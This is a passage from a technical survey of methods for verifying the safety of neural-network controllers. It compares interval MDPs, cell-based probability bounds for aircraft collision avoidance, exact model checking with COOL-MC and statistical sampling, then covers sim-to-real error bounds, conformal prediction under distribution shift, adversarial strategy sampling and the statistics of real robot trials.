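Bacci and Parker developed a method for networks that choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) summarizes the method, which groups the continuous states into a finite number of regions. The action probabilities vary within a region, so each transition gets a range of probabilities, and the resulting model is an *interval MDP*. Solving it for the worst case gives a bound that holds for every state in the region.

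For example, suppose a network brakes with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in a region that contains (3, 3), and otherwise holds. The brakes work with probability 0.8, so the vehicle slows down with a probability between 0.56 and 0.72. If the vehicle slows down and the network always brakes after that, the vehicle stops in time with probability 0.64. If the vehicle fails to slow down at (3, 3), it crashes. The crash probability from (3, 3) is therefore between 0.539 and 0.642. Bacci and Parker compute the ranges for the network's action probabilities from its weights with mixed-integer linear programming, which according to Gross and Spieker does not scale well to networks with many layers and neurons.

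Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, use an ordinary network verifier for networks that always choose the same action in the same state. They divide the state space into cells, and the verifier lists all actions that the network might choose somewhere in each cell c. If an action has several possible outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the bound is

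P(c) = max over actions of Σ pᵢ · (largest P of any cell that outcome i can reach).

Cells that contain a collision have P = 1. The method computes the other values iteratively. It assumes the worst action in each cell and the worst next cell for each outcome, so P(c) is at least the true probability for every state in the cell.

The bound can be far too high. Suppose the gap in the noisy braking example can be any real number, and the cells are 2 units wide. At speed 3 and a gap between 6 and 8, the network holds, and the gap shrinks to between 3 and 5. This range overlaps two cells, 2 to 4 and 4 to 6, and the method has to assume the worse one. From a gap between 2 and 4, even if braking succeeds twice, the gap shrinks to between 0 and 2 and then to between −1 and 1, which includes crashes, so the bound is 100%. With cells 1 unit wide, the method gives 48.8% for gaps from 6 to 7, which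 is exactly right.

Katz and colleagues applied the method to networks for vertical collision avoidance, which tell a pilot to climb or descend. In their model the pilot reacts one second late and accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time. They first fixed the intruder's descent at 90 feet per second and bounded the probability of a near collision for every start state 40 seconds before the aircraft meet:

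| Cells to split | Number of cells | Time | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| those in which the network may choose several actions | 340,000 | 3 min | 100% |
| also those whose possible next cells differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 9 min | 37.2% |
| the same, with a limit of 0.005 | 8.9 million | 26 min | 3.05% |
| also those in which the actions differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 106 min | 2.68% |

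For the full model, with any intruder speed in the permitted range, the bound was 6.05% after about ten days on nine processor cores. In the worst cell, both aircraft are descending fast and the intruder is about 660 feet below.

The 6% collision risk is an upper bound for the worst start state and a pilot who often does the wrong thing, and part of it comes from the approximation. Katz and colleagues compared their bounds with estimates from 1,000 simulations per point for several slices of the state space. The bounds were higher than the estimates but followed the same pattern. The analysis also exposed an error in how the team had generated the networks.

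The computation required can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. These networks have four inputs each, and Katz and colleagues do not expect the method to work for networks that process images.

### Every state the network can reach

If the model is already discrete, its states don't need to be grouped into cells. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that builds the whole Markov chain induced by a network. (Gros and colleagues, who developed DSMC, are a different group.) The tool begins with the start state, queries the network for an action, adds every state that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. It then passes the finished chain to Storm, a probabilistic model checker.

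For the noisy braking loop, this would give crash probabilities of 48.8% from (6, 3), 36% from (1, 2) and 20% from (0, 1). These values are exact apart from rounding, so they need no ε or δ. A single calculation covers every state in the chain, whereas sampling needs separate runs for each start state.

Memory sets the limit. Gross and colleagues tested COOL-MC on a laptop with 8 GB, using a grid on which a robot must avoid two moving obstacles:

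| Grid | States in the chain | Transitions | Building the chain | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1,000,000 | 29 million | 52 min | 4 min |
| 11 × 11 | 1,771,561 | 52 million | 65 min | 5 min |
| 12 × 12 | 2,985,984 | 89 million | 110 min | failed |

The smallest grid is 10 × 10, and the robot and two obstacles can each be in any of its 100 cells, which gives 100³ states. A computer with more memory could handle larger grids, but a third obstacle on the smallest grid would multiply the number of states by 100.

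How much the network reduces the model depends on the task. In a model of a taxi that must not run out of fuel, the chain has 252 states and the full MDP has 8,576. On the 10 × 10 grid, fixing the robot's actions eliminates only 7% of the states, because the obstacles move regardless of what the robot does. But it also removes three quarters of the transitions, which was enough for Storm to analyze the chain, although it had run out of memory on the full MDP.

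COOL-MC originally treated a network that chooses its actions at random as if it always took the most probable one. Gross and Spieker showed that this can be misleading. In a climbing game with falling objects, the simplified controller never collided, but the real one collided with probability 1, because there was no time limit and even a small risk per step adds up to certainty. Their extension of COOL-MC includes every action the network might take. In one test, this increased the number of states from 625 to 15,625 and the time from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes. The extension still requires discrete states and actions and a network without memory.

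Exact results make it easy to compare variants of a controller, because differences between them can't come from sampling noise. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) measures which inputs matter to a medical policy by removing one input at a time and recomputing the exact probability that the patient survives.

An exact probability is only as realistic as its model, however. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) analyzed a network that plans the maintenance of three bridges on a shared budget. The probability of a safety violation within 20 years was 3.5% with the network and 0% with the best possible policy. Gross made up the bridges' deterioration rates and cautions against taking the absolute figures at face value. The result shows that the network is suboptimal in this model, but it is little evidence of the risk to real bridges.

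### The same questions put to sampling

These methods differ from sampling in which start states they cover, what kind of answer they give and what they need from the network:

| Method | Start states | Answer | Access to the network | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reachability | all in a region | proof, counterexample or no result | weights | up to 12 state variables in ARCH-COMP |
| Backward search with rounding | all in a region | proof for the rounded program, or a counterexample | outputs | number of grid cells |
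| Katz and colleagues' cells | all in each cell | upper bound on the probability | weights | few inputs |
| COOL-MC | every state in the chain | exact probability | outputs | memory, 1.8 million states on a laptop |
| DSMC | one state or a random draw | estimate within ε, except with probability δ | outputs | number of runs, if failures are rare |

The usual argument against sampling is that it cannot rule out a failure that hasn't occurred yet. Bak and Tran tested this on ACAS Xu with 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, starting from uniformly random states. About one in 88,000 ended in a collision, and nearly all of these involved a slow ownship (the aircraft using ACAS Xu) and a fast intruder. (One sentence in the paper reverses the speeds, but the figures are clear.) The fastest ownship to collide in simulation was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search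 found a collision at 882. With shrinking vertical separation, another 150 million simulations produced only about seven collisions, none with an ownship faster than 343 feet per second, while the search found one at 964.

No aircraft above 500 feet per second collided at equal altitude in the simulations, so an engineer who had chosen that threshold in advance could correctly say, with 95% confidence, that such collisions occur in fewer than one in 50 million encounters of this kind. The engineer would still be wrong to claim that fast aircraft are safe.

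Advocates of sampling can reply that the distribution of encounters matters. An intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second, close to the speed of sound, may almost never meet an aircraft flying at 114 feet per second. An earlier study drew 1.5 million encounters from a distribution of actual maneuvers, included sensor noise, and estimated the probability of a near collision at about 10⁻⁴. That figure describes the risk in traffic, which a list of possible collisions does not. Bak and Tran object that it doesn't show whether the noise or the system itself caused a collision. A system can also reduce total collisions and still cause some that would not have happened without it, as in the encounter where it turned the aircraft back.

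The proofs depend on simplifications that a simulator doesn't need. Bak and Tran had to assume an intruder that flies straight, because no controller can guarantee safety against a faster intruder that is trying to collide. A simulator can let the intruder maneuver as real pilots do. Sampling also gives an answer when a proof attempt is inconclusive. For the docking spacecraft, 2,995 safe runs from random start states would show with 95% confidence that fewer than one start in a thousand leads to a violation.

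A partial proof can reduce the number of runs needed. If a proof covers 90% of all starts and 2,995 runs from the remaining 10% are all safe, the overall failure probability is below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Sampling alone would need 29,956 safe runs for the same claim. The saving depends on how much the proof covers. For CartPole with uniformly random start states, CORA's proof covers 2.6% of them and would save less than 3% of the runs.

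## From the sampled model to the deployed system

The braking network's crash probability of 48.8% from (6, 3) assumes that a braking attempt fails with probability 0.2. If the real brakes fail half the time, the crash probability is 87.5%, and more simulation with the failure probability set to 0.2 cannot reveal this. A million runs would reduce Okamoto's error bound to 0.14 percentage points, but the interval would still lie around 48.8%.

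### What the estimate takes for granted

The brake failure rate is only one of the assumptions behind the estimate. Each row of the table changes one of them and leaves the rest of the braking example alone:

| Assumption | What is different in reality | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | 48.8% |
| start state | the vehicle starts at a speed of 4 and a gap of 10 | 59.0% |
| brake failure rate | the brakes fail half the time | 87.5% |
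| independent failures | the brakes never work in one run out of five and always work in the others | 20% |
| simulated dynamics | the vehicle moves before its speed changes | 100% |
| sensor input | the gap reading is one unit too large | 100% |
| unchanged software | an update makes the program brake at every step | 13.6% |

In the row about independent failures, the first braking attempt still fails with probability 0.2, but failures now come in groups. The program that always brakes also crashes in 20% of runs on this road. Early braking prevents crashes in 35% of runs in the original model, but in none here. An engineer who measures only the average failure rate can therefore get both crash probabilities and the comparison between the two programs wrong.

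Measuring the failure rate takes real tests. Suppose the real brakes fail in 20 of 100 independent attempts. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the failure rate q runs from 12.7% to 29.2%, so the crash probability, 1 − (1 − q)³, could be between 33% and 64%. By comparison, 18,445 simulated runs add an error of only one percentage point. Making the error from q equally small would take about 23,000 real braking attempts. After a few hundred simulated runs, the engineer gains more from testing the brakes than from simulating.

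### A small error at every step

The formula 1 − (1 − q)³ works only for this small example. A general bound uses the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For brakes that fail 20% of the time and brakes that fail 50% of the time, this distance is 0.3.

Suppose that in every state, the model's distribution of the next state is within η of the real one. Two distributions at distance η overlap by 1 − η, so it is possible to draw a next state from each in such a way that the two draws coincide with probability 1 − η. Now let a simulated run and a real run start in the same state and draw all their steps this way. As long as they are in the same state, they stay together for another step with probability at least 1 − η. They are therefore identical for all T steps with probability at least (1 − η)ᵀ.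 Identical runs either both satisfy φ or both violate it, so the probability of any T-step property differs between model and reality by at most

1 − (1 − η)ᵀ ≤ ηT.

For η = 0.001 and T = 200, the bound 1 − (1 − η)ᵀ is 18.1%. A sampling error of ε = 0.01 brings the total margin to about 19 percentage points, and more runs can reduce only the one point that comes from sampling. Reducing the part due to the model's inaccuracy to one point would require an η of about 0.00005. If the distributions of start states also differ, by η₀, the bound becomes 1 − (1 − η₀)(1 − η)ᵀ.

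Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove the bound for Markov chains with finite or continuous state spaces. The two chains may have different states, as long as matched states carry the same labels, such as "crashed". No smaller bound holds in general. For example, suppose the real vehicle has a fault that causes a crash with probability 0.001 at every step, and the model omits it. The simulated vehicle never crashes, while the real one crashes in 18.1% of 200-step runs.

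Bian and Abate also connect the bound to how easily an observer can tell two systems apart. In this example, an observer who sees one run, equally likely to come from the model or the real system, can guess its source correctly at most 59% of the time, so a few test runs could easily miss the fault.

The same theorem covers the error from grouping continuous states into cells. In a weather model with humidity divided into 1,000 cells, Bian and Abate calculate a 36.54% chance of two rainy days in a row within three days. The exact value is 36.58%. (They state a maximum error of 0.3 percentage points, but their own condition on the number of cells guarantees only 0.6.)

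They warn against a weaker definition of closeness in earlier work. It links states that behave almost alike and then compares only the probabilities of reaching whole groups of linked states. A long chain of small differences can link two states that behave in opposite ways, so two systems may count as close even though one always reaches a target within two steps and the other never does.

The bound can be much larger than the actual change. In the braking example, a run has at most three braking attempts, and a distance of 0.3 at each gives a bound of 65.7 percentage points, while the actual change is 38.7 points. The bound is often useless for continuous systems. If the real brakes always reduce the speed by 0.99 instead of 1, the simulated and real next states never coincide, so the distance is 1, although the vehicle behaves almost the same. Camera images cause the same problem because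 a rendered image almost never matches a photograph pixel for pixel.

### How far apart the runs are

Measuring the distance between a simulated run and a real one makes more sense for such systems. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) give each run a *robustness* value. For a car in a hallway, this can be its smallest distance to a wall minus the required distance, so a negative value means a violation. If the real run never strays more than Δ from the simulated run with the same random disturbances, its robustness is at most Δ lower.

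Cleaveland and colleagues reverse the sign, so that higher values are worse, and summarize many runs in one risk value. *Value at risk* is the level that 90% of runs do not exceed, and CVaR is the average over the worst 10%. For both measures,

risk of the real system ≤ risk of the model + Δ.

If the distance varies from run to run, the risk of the distance can replace the worst case Δ. This gives a tighter bound but requires a risk measure for which the risk of a sum is never greater than the sum of the risks. CVaR has this property, but value at risk does not, so the theorem does not support the tighter bounds on value at risk that the paper also reports.

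In one case study, a small racing car had to take a right-hand turn in a hallway, steering by 21 lidar distances. The team trained six networks with an idealized lidar and tested each in 50,000 runs per sensor model. All six had negative risk values with the idealized lidar, but positive values both when five random lidar rays dropped out for the whole run and when a generative network trained on real lidar recordings produced the readings. The network with the best value at risk on the idealized lidar had the worst on the learned sensor model, so an engineer who relied on the idealized simulation would have picked the wrong network.

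The team then used the model with missing rays to bound the risk under the learned sensor model. The bounds on CVaR held, but they were 11 to 21 times the measured values.

The other case study concerns an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. It has to stay within a range of distances from the pipeline and return quickly if it leaves that range. Cleaveland and colleagues trained four networks on a simplified model and treated a detailed physics simulator as the real system. They used 5,000 runs of the simplified model and 300 of the detailed simulator. The networks' names refer to the safety range used in training:

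| Network | CVaR, simplified model | CVaR, detailed simulator | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −7.0 | −4.4 | 13.0 |
| 15 | 2.3 | 13.1 | 43.1 |
| 30 | −5.3 | 8.8 | 21.5 |
| 50 | −7.4 | −5.5 | 16.2 |

The simplified model ranked the four networks correctly, but it gave network 30 a negative risk value, while the detailed simulator gave it a positive one. All four bounds are positive, so they cannot show that any of the networks is safe, even networks 10 and 50, which did well in the detailed simulator.

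Both "real" systems in these studies were simulators, which, unlike a real vehicle, can repeat a run with the same random disturbances. As Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge, anyone with enough real runs to estimate the distance could use them to estimate the risk directly. One can calculate Δ without real runs from known limits on how strongly the dynamics, sensors and network amplify differences. But Δ then usually grows at every step, unless the loop dampens errors, as it did in the line-following robot.

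### Reserving room for a shift

In the basic version of conformal prediction that Lindemann and colleagues describe, each of K past runs gets a score, with higher scores being worse. The bound is the score at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, counting from the smallest. For 99 runs and δ = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest score. A new run's score exceeds it with probability at most 5% if the run comes from the same distribution as the past ones. Conformal prediction can also allow for a difference between past and future runs.

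Suppose the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is at most r. The engineer can compensate by replacing 1 − δ with 1 − δ + r, a rule that follows from the formulas in *When Environments Shift* (2026). For r = 0.03, the bound becomes the 98th smallest of the 99 scores. A run from the old distribution stays below this bound with probability at least 98%, and the shift can reduce that probability by at most three percentage points. If r is as large as δ, the method gives no finite bound. In the 200-step example, r could be 18.1%, so the method could not guarantee a failure probability below 18.1%.

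The same paper describes an alternative based on the Lévy-Prokhorov distance. This distance allows every score to change slightly and a small share of runs to change completely. It therefore suits cases such as brakes that are slightly weaker than expected, which total variation handles badly.

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes how to use such a correction while a system is running. A monitor predicts the next part of the run, adds a conformal margin that allows for a limited shift, and calculates the lowest robustness possible within that margin. If this value is negative, a safety override takes over, much as a shield would.

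All these methods require the engineer to supply the size of the shift, and the old runs contain no information about it. A few runs of the deployed system can reveal a large shift but cannot rule out a small one.

### Choices that have no probability

Engineers cannot measure the probabilities of some choices, such as when another driver pulls out, which program an operating system runs first, or which moment an attacker picks to do the most harm.

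Suppose the braking vehicle is at (6, 3) with working brakes, and an attacker can push the wall one unit closer, once, before any of the vehicle's four moves. The network receives the new gap immediately. A push before the first move is harmless because the network brakes one step earlier. A push before any of the other three moves causes a crash. So the crash probability is either 0 or 1, depending on the attacker's strategy.

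If a simulator tossed a coin before each move to decide whether the attacker pushes, the crash probability would be 7/16, or about 44%. If it picked at random from the five possible plans, one of which is never to push, the probability would be 60%. Both numbers assume an attacker who acts at random rather than one who wants a crash.

SMC therefore needs a strategy for every open choice before it can produce a run. *Lightweight strategy sampling* tries many strategies without storing any of them as a table. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, describe how it works:

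1. Draw a random 32-bit number σ to identify a strategy.
2. Start a run. Whenever a state s offers k options, combine σ with s and apply a hash function, which turns them into a number that looks random. The remainder after dividing this number by k determines the option.
3. Estimate the probability of φ under σ from many runs.
4. Repeat this with other values of σ, and keep the most extreme result.

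The same σ always leads to the same choice in the same state, so the memory required does not grow with the model. If the hash function receives only part of the state, the strategy can depend only on that part. This is useful for modeling an attacker who can see the vehicle's position but not its speed.

In the small example, 7 of the attacker's 16 strategies cause a crash, so the chance that none of ten randomly chosen strategies causes one is only 0.3%. But if an attacker has to make the right choice between two options in each of 20 states, only about one strategy in a million succeeds, and a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including it. A 32-bit number can identify only 4.3 billion strategies, and a model with 33 such choices has twice as many.

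The highest crash probability in the sample is only a lower bound on the worst case. D'Argenio and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation, because calculating the chance of having missed the most extreme strategy is essentially as hard as solving the original problem. To keep even this bound valid, they divide the error probability among the strategies and test the selected ones again with fresh runs, which are the same remedies as for choosing among checkpoints.

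The experiments used fewer than 10,000 strategies per model to look for the best trade-offs between several goals. For a deep-sea treasure hunt with 26 million states, the solutions were within a factor of 1.7 to 3.1 of the optimum after less than half a minute. For a task of carrying breakable bottles, with 41 million states, they were off by a factor of 43 to 117. An exact tool failed to finish either model within an hour. When a model is small enough, however, exact model checking can find the worst strategy with certainty.

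### Trials on real robots

Testing the real machine avoids errors in the simulated dynamics and sensors, but each run takes time and usually needs a person to reset the scene. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), evaluations of robots that handle objects are often limited to 10 to 60 trials, and researchers often do not report whether their comparisons are statistically valid.

So few trials support only modest claims. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials give a lower limit of 83.2% on the success rate, at 95% confidence. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per controller, for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that reporting a single success rate takes about 100 trials, which gives a margin of error of ten percentage points in the worst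 case.

Thirty trials can be enough to show a large improvement. In *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), a robot using the proposed method assembled a gear in 25 of 30 trials, while the best competing method succeeded in 11. The 95% Wilson intervals for the success rates, 66.4% to 92.7% and 21.9% to 54.5%, do not overlap. But the proposed method's failure rate could still be from 7% to 34%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage, is slightly wider.

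Scoring each trial on a continuous scale of progress, instead of yes or no, can reduce the number of trials needed to choose between two controllers. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which continuous scores established a difference in 18 trials instead of 80. Such scores do not replace an estimate of the failure probability.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a few real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. For example, suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 further scenes, each run both in simulation and on the real robot, it succeeds in 88% of the simulations but only 70% of the real trials. The simulator overestimates the success rate in these scenes by 18 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 90% − 18% = 72%. Its confidence interval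 must account for uncertainty in both the correction and the simulated results.

The team tested a robot arm on about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. For a controller trained to put a tomato on a plate, they used 60 of these objects at a time and up to 700 additional simulated ones. Each object's score was the average of five attempts, so 60 objects required 300 attempts by the real robot. Adding the simulated objects narrowed the 90% interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved about a quarter of the real trials.

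Using paired real and simulated trials to correct the simulator's estimate helps only if the simulator predicts the outcomes of individual trials. If the real system succeeds 70% of the time, the variance of a real outcome is 0.21. If simulation and reality disagree in 10% of pairs, the variance of their difference is at most 0.10, so the correction needs fewer real trials than testing without the simulator. If the simulated outcome is independent of the real one and succeeds 90% of the time, the variance of the difference is 0.30, and ignoring the simulator would be better. In one experiment by Badithela and colleagues, the correlation between simulated and real outcomes was about −0.05, and adding simulations did not narrow the interval estimate.

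The guarantee also assumes that the real and simulated objects come from the same distribution, but the additional simulated objects came from a separate digital collection, which the team filtered to resemble the real ones. They point out that no sufficiently large set of real objects with matching digital models exists yet. The 120 objects also have to represent everything the robot might have to handle. For a claim about unfamiliar objects, the sample size is the number of objects, so 300 attempts with three objects provide little evidence about a fourth.

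Real trials may not be independent, either. *Physical AI* lists shared setups, operators and continuous operation as possible causes of correlation. If a team performs 60 trials in six sessions of ten, and the correlation between trials in the same session is 0.2, the variance of the average is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as high as for independent trials. The 60 trials then estimate the average only as precisely as about 21 independent ones. Spreading them over more days and operators would help, but only if the software stays the same throughout, including the control rate and the number of past observations the network receives.
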